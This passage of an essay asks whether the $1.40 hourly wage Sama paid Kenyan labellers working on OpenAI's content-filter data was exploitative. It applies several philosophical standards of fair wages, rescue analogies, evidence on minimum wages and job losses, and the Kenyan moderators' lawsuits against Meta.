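Sollars and Englander suggest dividing the surplus equally. They chose this rule mainly because it is simple, and because two people who can't agree on anything more complicated may settle on half each. They accept the odd consequence that a worker who gets more than half of the surplus exploits the firm. But unlike most of the alternatives, the rule gives a definite answer once we know the lowest wage the worker would accept and the highest the firm could pay.

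The highest wage Sama could have paid was OpenAI's price minus all its other costs for an hour of labelling. These included premises, managers, quality analysts, counselling, taxes, unpaid time between projects and a normal return for investors. So, for harmless work,

fair wage = ($1 + OpenAI's price − Sama's other costs) ÷ 2

Sama's other costs are the largest unknown. If they were $7.50 an hour, Sama could have paid up to $5, and the fair wage was $3. A wage of $1.40 was fair only if those costs were $10.70, or about 86% of the price. In that case, Sama and the worker would each have gained 40 cents an hour.

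The price is also uncertain, because Sama may not have billed OpenAI for every hour its staff worked. If three dozen people worked full-time for the whole four months, OpenAI's total of about $150,000 comes to $5.26 an hour. The real figure was probably between $5.26 and $12.50, depending on how many people worked on the project and for how long.

| Other costs, as a share of the price | Fair wage if Sama got $12.50 per hour worked | Fair wage if Sama got $5.26 per hour worked |
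|---|---|---|
| 40% | $4.25 | $2.08 |
| 60% | $3.00 | $1.55 |
| 80% | $1.75 | $1.03 |

At the higher price, the wage was unfair by the standard of equal division unless Sama's other costs were very high. At the lower price, $1.40 was fair if other costs took up about two thirds of the price, which is quite possible for a company with offices, supervisors and an American headquarters. If the worker's reservation wage was 60 cents, every figure in the table falls by 20 cents. Anyone who judges the wage only by comparing $12.50 with $1.40 is therefore assuming a lot about Sama's finances.

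The table also leaves out OpenAI's gain. If an hour of labelling was worth $20 to OpenAI, it gained at least $7.50 on top of whatever Sama and the worker made. Dividing the total gain equally among all three would give the worker more, but only OpenAI could say what the labels were worth to it.

Applying Mikhail Valdman's theory requires the same missing figures. In *A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation* (2009), he argues that it is wrong to extract excessive benefits from people who cannot reasonably refuse an offer. An applicant with a similar job elsewhere could reasonably have refused Sama's offer, but someone with no income and rent to pay perhaps couldn't. Whether Sama took too much from her depends on how much it profited from her work. A profit of 40 cents an hour would hardly be excessive, but $4 might be.

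### Putting a price on the harm

All these calculations assume the work was harmless. If it made people ill, a fair wage also had to compensate them for that. The $70 monthly bonus came to about $280 over the four months of the project. Two years without work would cost a labeller about $4,080 at her basic salary. If more than about 7 in 100 labellers lost two years of work, the whole group's bonuses combined would not have covered the lost pay, let alone treatment or suffering.

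Nobody knows what share of the labellers became seriously ill. Suppose one in four did, and each illness cost the worker $8,000 in lost pay, treatment and distress. The average harm would then be $2,000 per labeller, or about $2.50 an hour over 792 hours of work. This would raise the reservation wage of someone who knew the risk from $1 to $3.50 an hour. At $1.40, the average worker would have been $2.10 worse off for every hour she worked.

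Under an equal division, the fair wage rises by only half of the $2.50. The worker is still repaid the full $2.50, but she and the firm then split a surplus that the harm has made smaller. If Sama got $12.50 and its other costs took 60%, the fair wage goes up from $3.00 to $4.25. If it got $5.26 with the same share of costs, it could pay at most $2.10, so no wage would have benefited both sides. In that case, either OpenAI would have had to pay more or nobody should have done the work.

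Spending on care can be better for workers than a higher wage. If good counselling and shorter shifts cost 50 cents an hour and reduced the harm from $2.50 to $1, they would add $1 an hour to the surplus. So it matters how much of OpenAI's fee went on care and whether that care worked. Spending on useful treatment would justify a gap between the price Sama charged and the wages it paid, but the labellers Perrigo interviewed said they got little help.

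A higher wage is also an imprecise way to compensate people for illness. If every labeller gets an extra $2,000, three in four receive money for an illness they never have, while the fourth is still $6,000 short. Insurance, or a promise to pay for treatment and lost earnings, would direct the money to those who become ill.

These calculations assume that the workers know the risk. If an employer hides it, applicants can't ask for extra pay or look for something safer. Even if he secretly added the right amount to a worker's wage, he would still have made a decision about her health that was hers to make. Compensating her after an injury wouldn't change this, because he needed her consent before she took the risk.

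Sama had moderated Facebook content since 2019, so by late 2021 it had reason to know that disturbing material could harm its staff. Unlike an employer unaware of the risk, it could warn the labellers before they started, so what it told them matters as much as the size of the bonus.

### When the complaint is about power

Nicholas Vrousalis would say that these sums leave out the main wrong. In *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination* (2013), he argues that exploiters use their power over vulnerable people to enrich themselves. A manager who can set impossible quotas and dismiss anyone who complains keeps that power even if the staff's pay doubles.

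On this view, it matters most whether Sama's labellers could refuse a batch of text, challenge their targets or join a union without fear of losing their jobs. OpenAI believed that they could refuse assignments, which doesn't fit well with the pressure workers described. Pay still gives workers some power, because someone with savings can afford to walk out sooner. In the trial, people with a referral to Sama had about 7,700 shillings more in savings than the control group. But a union or a second employer would limit a manager's power more than another dollar an hour would.

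The standards lead to these verdicts on the labellers' pay:

| Standard | Fair wage | Verdict on $1.40 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive market price (Wertheimer) | About $1, plus what informed workers would want for the harm | Too low if the harm was worth more than about 40 cents an hour |
| No excessive benefit from people who can't refuse (Valdman) | Depends on what Sama and OpenAI gained | No verdict without their accounts |
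| Price without earlier injustice (Steiner) | Unknown | Can't be applied |
| Basic needs (Sample and Snyder) | Probably more than 27,000 shillings a month after tax in Nairobi | Probably too low for a family, and wrong if the companies could afford more |
| Equal division (Sollars and Englander) | About $1 to $4.25 for harmless work | Probably too low at $12.50, uncertain at $5.26, and too low at either price if the harm was serious |
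| Freedom from domination (Vrousalis) | None | Depends on the workers' power, not their pay |

Whether the wage was fair depends more on how much the text harmed the workers than on which of these theories is right. If the harm was small, the wage was fair by a market standard and may also have been fair by equal division. But if the average worker would have needed more than 40 cents an hour to make up for the harm, the job at $1.40 was worse than her alternatives, and even the argument from choice no longer supports the wage.

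### Would higher pay have cost jobs?

Benjamin Powell and Matt Zwolinski argue that raising sweatshop wages reduces employment, and that campaigns for better pay therefore hurt the people they are meant to help. Sollars and Englander agree, relying largely on David Neumark and William Wascher's 2007 review of 102 minimum wage studies. Nearly two thirds of the studies pointed fairly consistently to job losses, while only eight pointed to gains. Of the 33 studies Neumark and Wascher found most credible, 28 pointed to losses.

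Fifteen of the studies covered developing countries, and twelve of these found job losses for at least some groups. The results were often mixed. One study found losses in Colombia but not in Mexico, and another found that young, unskilled workers lost jobs while women gained them. Sollars and Englander also cite two later South African studies, one of domestic workers and one of five industries, that found no significant losses.

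They concede that counting studies doesn't settle the matter, because a count gives a tiny job loss the same weight as a large one. Losing 1% of jobs might be acceptable if everyone else got a 20% rise. Economists also remain divided. Arindrajit Dube reviewed the international evidence for the British government in 2019 and concluded that minimum wages had so far had little effect on employment, though most of his evidence came from rich countries.

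Higher minimum wages can also hurt poor people by raising prices. Sollars and Englander report a study of Indonesia in which one poor household in five gained income from a higher minimum wage, while the other four lost. This is a serious objection to a national minimum wage as a remedy for poverty. It has less force against higher pay for data work, because foreign companies would bear most of the extra cost and food prices in Nairobi would hardly change.

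The closest evidence on campaigns against particular companies also comes from Indonesia. In *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (2010), Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse studied the campaigns of the 1990s that put pressure on Nike, Adidas and Reebok over their suppliers. They compared wages and jobs at foreign-owned and exporting textile, shoe and clothing factories with those at other factories, before and after the campaigns. Real wages rose strongly in the targeted factories, and they found no significant effect on employment there. But profits and investment fell, and smaller factories became more likely to close.

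Sollars and Englander list this study among those that found job losses. It found losses from Indonesia's minimum wage, which rose steeply in the same years, but not from the campaigns. The difference makes sense because a minimum wage applies to every employer, including those with no money to spare, while the activists chose famous brands that could afford to pay more and had reputations to protect. OpenAI was not yet a household name in 2021, but it is more like Nike than a small Indonesian workshop.

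Doubling an agent's take-home pay from $1.40 to $2.80 would have added 11% to a price of $12.50 for OpenAI, before any extra tax. If OpenAI had responded by buying 11% less labelling, about four of the 36 jobs would have gone. With a price of $5.26 per hour worked, the same rise would have added 27%, and about ten jobs might have gone.

For harmless work at $1.40 an hour, the 36 labellers each gained 40 cents an hour over their alternatives, or $14.40 in total. At $2.80, each would gain $1.80, so eight of them would together gain as much as all 36 did at $1.40. The group's total gain was so small that the raise would have to eliminate more than 28 of the 36 jobs before the labellers as a whole were worse off. That doesn't justify sacrificing those jobs, since the people who lost them would still be worse off.

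Higher pay might also have changed who got the jobs. At $2.80 an hour, more university graduates would have applied, and Sama might have hired them instead of people from Nairobi's poorest districts. Sollars and Englander find that the least skilled workers usually suffer most from higher minimum wages. Sama could have avoided this by continuing to recruit through organisations in those districts, at least as long as its clients were satisfied with the work.

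If only one contractor raises its price, it also risks losing the client to a cheaper rival. The risk is much smaller if the client insists on better pay and agrees to cover the cost, because no contractor can then win the work by paying workers less.

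## How far does the rescue case apply to outsourced work?

A higher wage may put somebody out of work, but a boat owner who lowers his fee can still save just as many people. Employment differs from rescue in other ways too, some of which favour the employer and some the worker. We can test how much each difference matters by adding it to the calm lake case, in which the boat owner asks $50,000 for ten minutes' rowing worth $20, and seeing whether we judge him differently.

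### A rescue that lasts 100 days

A job can last for years, much longer than a rescue. Suppose a man has broken his back on a small island, moving him would be dangerous for the next 100 days, and only one boat owner can bring him food. Each trip costs the owner $20 in time and fuel. For a single trip, the owner should charge $20 at most. But 100 trips cost $2,000 and take up part of every day for three months, which is more than the duty of easy rescue normally requires. The owner can reasonably charge enough to earn something from them, but he still can't charge $500 a trip.

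The length of a job partly favours the employer, because the duty of easy rescue doesn't require anyone to support a stranger for years. But it also strengthens the worker's complaint, because a long relationship gives the stronger side more chances to change the terms. The boat owner could charge $20 a trip for a month, then $500 once the man has eaten his own supplies. Similarly, an employer can raise targets or cut a bonus after a worker has given up her other work. A company that pays the same wage every month has also had time to think about it, so it lacks the partial excuse of a boat owner who names an absurd price in the confusion of an emergency.

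Unlike the injured man, a worker can leave. If the injured man could get home by himself after ten days, the owner could overcharge him for only ten days. Similarly, the right to quit protects a worker more the sooner she could find other work.

### Repaying with work

Suppose the drowning man has no money, and the boat owner will save him in return for four hours' work. At $5 an hour, the work is worth $20, the same as the fee that seemed acceptable before. If the work is sweeping the boathouse, the deal is still acceptable. But suppose he has to strip paint in a closed shed, and the fumes give one person in ten a lung disease that costs $50,000 in treatment and lost earnings. The boat owner then imposes an average cost of $5,000 on the man to get $20 worth of work.

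This deal is wrong, although the man is still better off than if he had drowned and the owner has gained no more than a fair fee. A theory based only on how much the stronger side gains could not explain why. The owner is at fault because he treats the man's health as if it didn't matter. If a $10 mask would keep out the fumes, he has to provide one. This difference counts heavily against an employer whose work makes people ill, even if the employer earns very little from it.

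An employer could reply that a labeller may stop at any time, while the rescued man has already been rescued and owes the hours. This is a real difference, but the freedom to stop protects the labeller only if the illness gives some warning before it becomes serious. Unlike a man in the water, a job applicant also has time to consider the risk, provided that somebody tells her about it.

Work also differs from money in that it produces something. Suppose the man in the water has found a lost net with $1,000 worth of fish in it. He can tie a rope to the net, but only the boat can haul it in. Once they have landed the catch together, he seems to have a claim to part of the $1,000, even in a storm, when the boat's owner had no duty to come out. Kates thought that workers had this kind of claim and disaster victims didn't. The owner might answer that the rescue was the man's share. That answer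 is weak on the calm lake, because he had a duty to rescue the man anyway. It is stronger in the storm, because he took a risk to save him, but it still doesn't show that a rescue and no fish is a fair division.

### Tired swimmers

In the Nairobi trial, most of the control group found other work, so most applicants to Sama were not in the position of a drowning man. For many, a closer comparison is a swimmer who could reach the shore alone, but only after two exhausting hours. A boat owner offers him a lift for $100. The lift costs the owner $20, so he is overcharging, but this is far less serious than demanding a man's life savings. The owner could not charge him $50,000, because he would swim instead.

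Better alternatives help the employer's case, since they make workers' need less grave and limit how bad a deal they will accept. But an employer pays the same wage to people in very different positions. Suppose the boat owner asks ten people for $100 each, and seven are tired and three are drowning. He may be within his rights to charge the seven that much and still owe the other three a rescue at cost. An employer usually can't tell which applicants are desperate, but it can know that some are, especially if it recruits in districts where half the people have no work.

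Even when workers are desperate, an employer's duty to help them is more doubtful than a passer-by's duty to rescue someone. The passer-by can fulfil his duty in ten minutes, while an employer in Nairobi could hire people for years without running out of applicants. Suppose that hundreds of people are in trouble on the lake, and that the boat owner has already rescued thirty of them for free. He is worn out, and hardly anyone would blame him for going home. Instead he offers to save one more person for $50,000.

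I think most people would still call this extortion, though with less confidence than in the original case.

The owner has no remaining duty, so anyone who condemns him must object to the price or to his use of the man's desperation. Someone who accepts the nonworseness argument will say that the owner is permitted to make the offer. The analogy is therefore weaker because the duty to hire is disputed, but it does not fail.

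### More swimmers than seats

A second boat on the calm lake brought the fee down to about $20 because there were more seats than people who needed them. The lower fee therefore doesn't show that a worker with several possible employers has little to complain about when workers outnumber jobs. Suppose instead that ten owners have three seats each and 100 people are in the water. Thirty of them can raise more than $10,000 and the other 70 can't. A fee of just over $10,000 will fill every seat, so no owner has any reason to undercut the rest.

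No owner has a monopoly, and the owners haven't agreed on a price, but the fee is still 500 times what a rescue costs. The high fee doesn't save more people, because the thirty seats would fill at any price. It only ensures that the richest thirty survive and that the owners get their money. If the owners charged $20 and drew lots, they would save just as many people.

Competition between employers also does little to raise wages when many more people want jobs than employers will hire, so this difference favours the employer less than it first seems to. The employer's best defence is that profits attract competitors. A fee of $10,000 may bring more boats to the lake next year, and low wages may bring more companies to Nairobi. These are predictions about how other people will behave, and they need evidence.

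### Saving two people roughly

The rescue case supports low wages most strongly when treating people better means saving fewer of them. Suppose two people are drowning and a rescue service has only $100 left. It can spend all of it bringing one person ashore in comfort, or spend $50 each towing both on a rope, which will leave them badly bruised. It should tow both, and neither could reasonably complain about the bruises. Similarly, an employer might say that it hired two people at $1.50 an hour because it could have hired only one at $3.

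The verdict depends on the budget. If the service had $200 and kept $100 of it as profit, both swimmers could complain, because the service could have saved both in comfort. An employer who defends low pay by pointing to the number of jobs has to show that it couldn't afford better pay, or that paying more would have reduced hiring.

Whether the bruising is justified also depends on what the second person gains. If he is only a tired swimmer, the service would be bruising a drowning man to spare somebody else a long swim, which is much harder to justify. An extra job is often more like this. By the earlier estimate, a labeller doing harmless work at $1.40 an hour gained about 40 cents an hour over her alternatives. That is worth having, but a case in which the second person's life is at stake exaggerates what people lose when fewer are hired.

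### The hired crew

So far, one person has owned the boat, set the terms and kept the money. In outsourced work, different companies do these things. Suppose a mill owner in a distant city buys labour from a boat company. The company's crew go out in rough weather, when nobody has a duty to go, and offer swimmers a rescue and $100 in return for 100 hours' work for the mill. The crew can't change these terms. The mill owner decides how much to pay the company and never meets the swimmers.

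In each version below, the company spends $300 per worker on its boats and crew, and the worker gets the same deal.

| Version | Value of the work to the mill | Price the mill pays | Company keeps | Mill owner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous price | $1,050 | $1,000 | $600 | $50 |
| Squeezed contractor | $1,050 | $420 | $20 | $630 |
| Even split | $1,050 | $725 | $325 | $325 |
| Little to share | $450 | $420 | $20 | $30 |

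If the mill owner pays the company a generous price, the company could pay the worker several hundred dollars more without anyone else's agreement, so the complaint is mainly against the company. If he pays a low price, the company has only $20 to spare, and he takes nearly all the gain although he has never made the worker an offer. If they split the gain evenly and $100 is too little for the worker, both take unfair advantage of him, and neither is excused because the other does too. If each gave up $100, the worker would get three times as much. In the last version there is hardly anything to divide, so although the worker may still be too poor to live decently, it is hard to say that either the company or the mill owner is exploiting him.

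The size of a contractor's gain matters less if it can't influence the terms. A squeezed contractor should bargain for a better price, but suppose the mill is its only customer and won't pay more. Pummer's conditional permissions suggest that the contractor may then keep its boats running, since closing would leave people in the water. It can't use this defence if five other mills were offering $700 and it chose the $420 contract because that one was easier to get.

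The mill owner's responsibility also depends on what he knows. If the company shows him forged payslips for $600, he benefits from an unfair deal without knowingly taking advantage of anyone, though he should put it right when he finds out. If he never asks, he has less of an excuse, particularly if he knows what it costs to run a boat and can work out how little is left for wages. Distance doesn't excuse him in itself, because seeing the swimmers through a telescope would change his responsibility only by changing what he knew.

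Neither OpenAI nor Sama fits the rescue case exactly. OpenAI left pay and counselling to Sama and may not have known what each labeller earned. But it chose the passages and could tell without visiting Kenya that they would be disturbing, so it had a reason to check that the counselling worked. Sama saw the workers every day and set their pay. It could also refuse work, as it did when it cancelled the contracts, so it had more freedom than a hired crew.

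The companies haven't published the figures needed to tell which version of the mill is closest to Sama's case. If Sama received $12.50 per hour worked and had modest costs, it looks like the company that got a generous price. If it received $5.26, it looks more like the squeezed contractor, unless the labels were worth little to OpenAI as well.

### The moderators' cases against Meta

Kenyan judges have had to consider a similar legal question about clients and contractors, in cases against Meta rather than OpenAI. Daniel Motaung sued Meta and Sama in 2022. In March 2023 a group of moderators, which grew to more than 180, sued Meta, Sama and Majorel. Meta asked the court to remove it from both cases, arguing that it was a foreign company that didn't trade in Kenya and that the moderators' contracts were with Sama. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, answered that Facebook had millions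 of users in Kenya and that Meta paid tax there. She also cited an earlier Kenyan decision for the principle that whoever assigns and supervises outsourced work can't escape liability when it harms the workers.

In June 2023 the moderators won an interim ruling from the Employment and Labour Relations Court in *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023). Justice Byram Ongaya found that Meta was their "primary or principal" employer and Sama its agent, mostly because of Meta's control over the work. On the evidence before him, Meta owned the work, provided the digital workspace, set the rules, supervised the moderators with digital tools and determined their pay. Sama recruited and trained them, managed personnel and provided the office. He had not seen the outsourcing contract, and remarked that the companies had offered little evidence about their relationship.

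He ordered the companies not to end the moderators' contracts before the trial and to provide proper medical care. He also restricted Meta from giving the work to new staff at Majorel. Majorel's lawyer later said that these orders had stopped its moderation work and forced it to make more than 200 people redundant. If so, protecting one group of workers led to job losses for another, a conflict like the one in the case of the two swimmers. However, Majorel had an interest in blaming the orders.

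The Court of Appeal gave two relevant judgments on 20 September 2024. In *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), it dismissed Meta's appeals, so Meta remained a defendant in both cases. The judges left the factual question of whether Meta employed the moderators to a full hearing. In *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024), they set aside Ongaya's ruling "in its entirety". They objected that he had settled disputed facts at an interim stage, before cross-examination. They didn't decide whether he was right about Meta.

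Later accounts can make the moderators' victory look larger than it was. Malalo and Holland (2023), in *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court*, quoted the campaign group Foxglove as saying that Meta could "no longer hide behind outsourcers". Foxglove was relying on the June ruling, which was then still in force. But Nothias, in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, an overview based on a talk in March 2026, still reports that a judge held that Meta was the "true employer" and doesn't mention that the higher court had set the ruling aside. Nothias also describes a failed mediation in 2023, which Mutemi accused the companies of using to buy time.

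The cases have moved slowly since then. Capital News' *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026) reported that the court had postponed rulings due that February. One of the moderators, Kiana Monique Arendse, said the long dispute had made it harder for her to find work and support her family.

In April the employment court ordered a Meta director, Laura O'Hanlon, to be cross-examined on her affidavit, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). The moderators dispute her statements that Meta had no part in hiring or dismissing them and that its moderation system had no surveillance features. The court also refused to dismiss Motaung's amended petition, and the parties were waiting for a hearing date.

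In mid-November 2026 Ngugi still described the litigation as a test of whether Meta could avoid responsibility for the moderators' welfare because it had never formally employed them. So the moderators have established that they can sue Meta in Kenya, but not that Meta was their employer. The High Court has also agreed to hear a separate case against Meta over hate speech in Ethiopia. Gathimba (2026) explains in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the court based its jurisdiction on the Nairobi moderation centre.

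### Liability and responsibility

Whether Meta was the moderators' employer is a separate question from whether it exploited them. A mill owner who sets all his workers' hours and pays them well may be their employer in law without taking unfair advantage of anyone. The mill owner who squeezes his contractor keeps $630 of the gain from each worker, even though he may have no legal relationship with them.

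The moderators' claims also go well beyond pay and include forced labour, human trafficking, discrimination and unlawful dismissal. They could win damages for their dismissal without any judge deciding whether their wages were fair. They could also lose against Meta because their contracts were with Sama, even if Meta had pushed the price of the work so low that Sama couldn't pay them properly.

But the same evidence can bear on both questions. If the trial confirms that Meta determined the moderators' pay, Meta can't blame Sama for it, whatever the contracts say. Eastleigh Voice's *Kenya court finds Meta can be sued over moderator layoffs* reports that Meta answered earlier complaints about conditions in Kenya by saying it requires its partners to provide industry-leading conditions. A client that can insist on good conditions can presumably insist on better pay too, so it is harder for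 Meta to treat wages as the contractor's business alone.

None of this evidence would apply directly to OpenAI, which had its own contracts with Sama and isn't a defendant in these cases.

### Using the analogy

The argument from choice fails despite the differences between rescue and employment. The man who strips paint in the shed and the thirty people who paid $10,000 for a seat all agreed to deals that left them better off than drowning.

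The analogy can't show that a particular wage is too low. We know that $50,000 is an outrageous fee because the rescue cost only $20. To judge a wage the same way, a critic needs to know how the work affected the worker, what the contractor's other costs were and what the client gained. The analogy also can't show that a company had a duty to hire anyone. A critic who starts from the calm lake has already assumed this duty, just as a defender who starts from the storm has assumed there was none.

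A rescue case that matched the labellers' job in every respect would have more swimmers than seats, and some swimmers would be drowning while others were only tired. A contractor would run the boats for a distant client who had no clear duty to send them. The swimmers would repay the rescue with months of work that might make them ill, though they could stop whenever they liked. Few people would have a confident opinion about the right price for this rescue. They would first have to ask how harmful the work was and who could afford to offer better terms, and they would have to ask the same questions about the wage even without the comparison.
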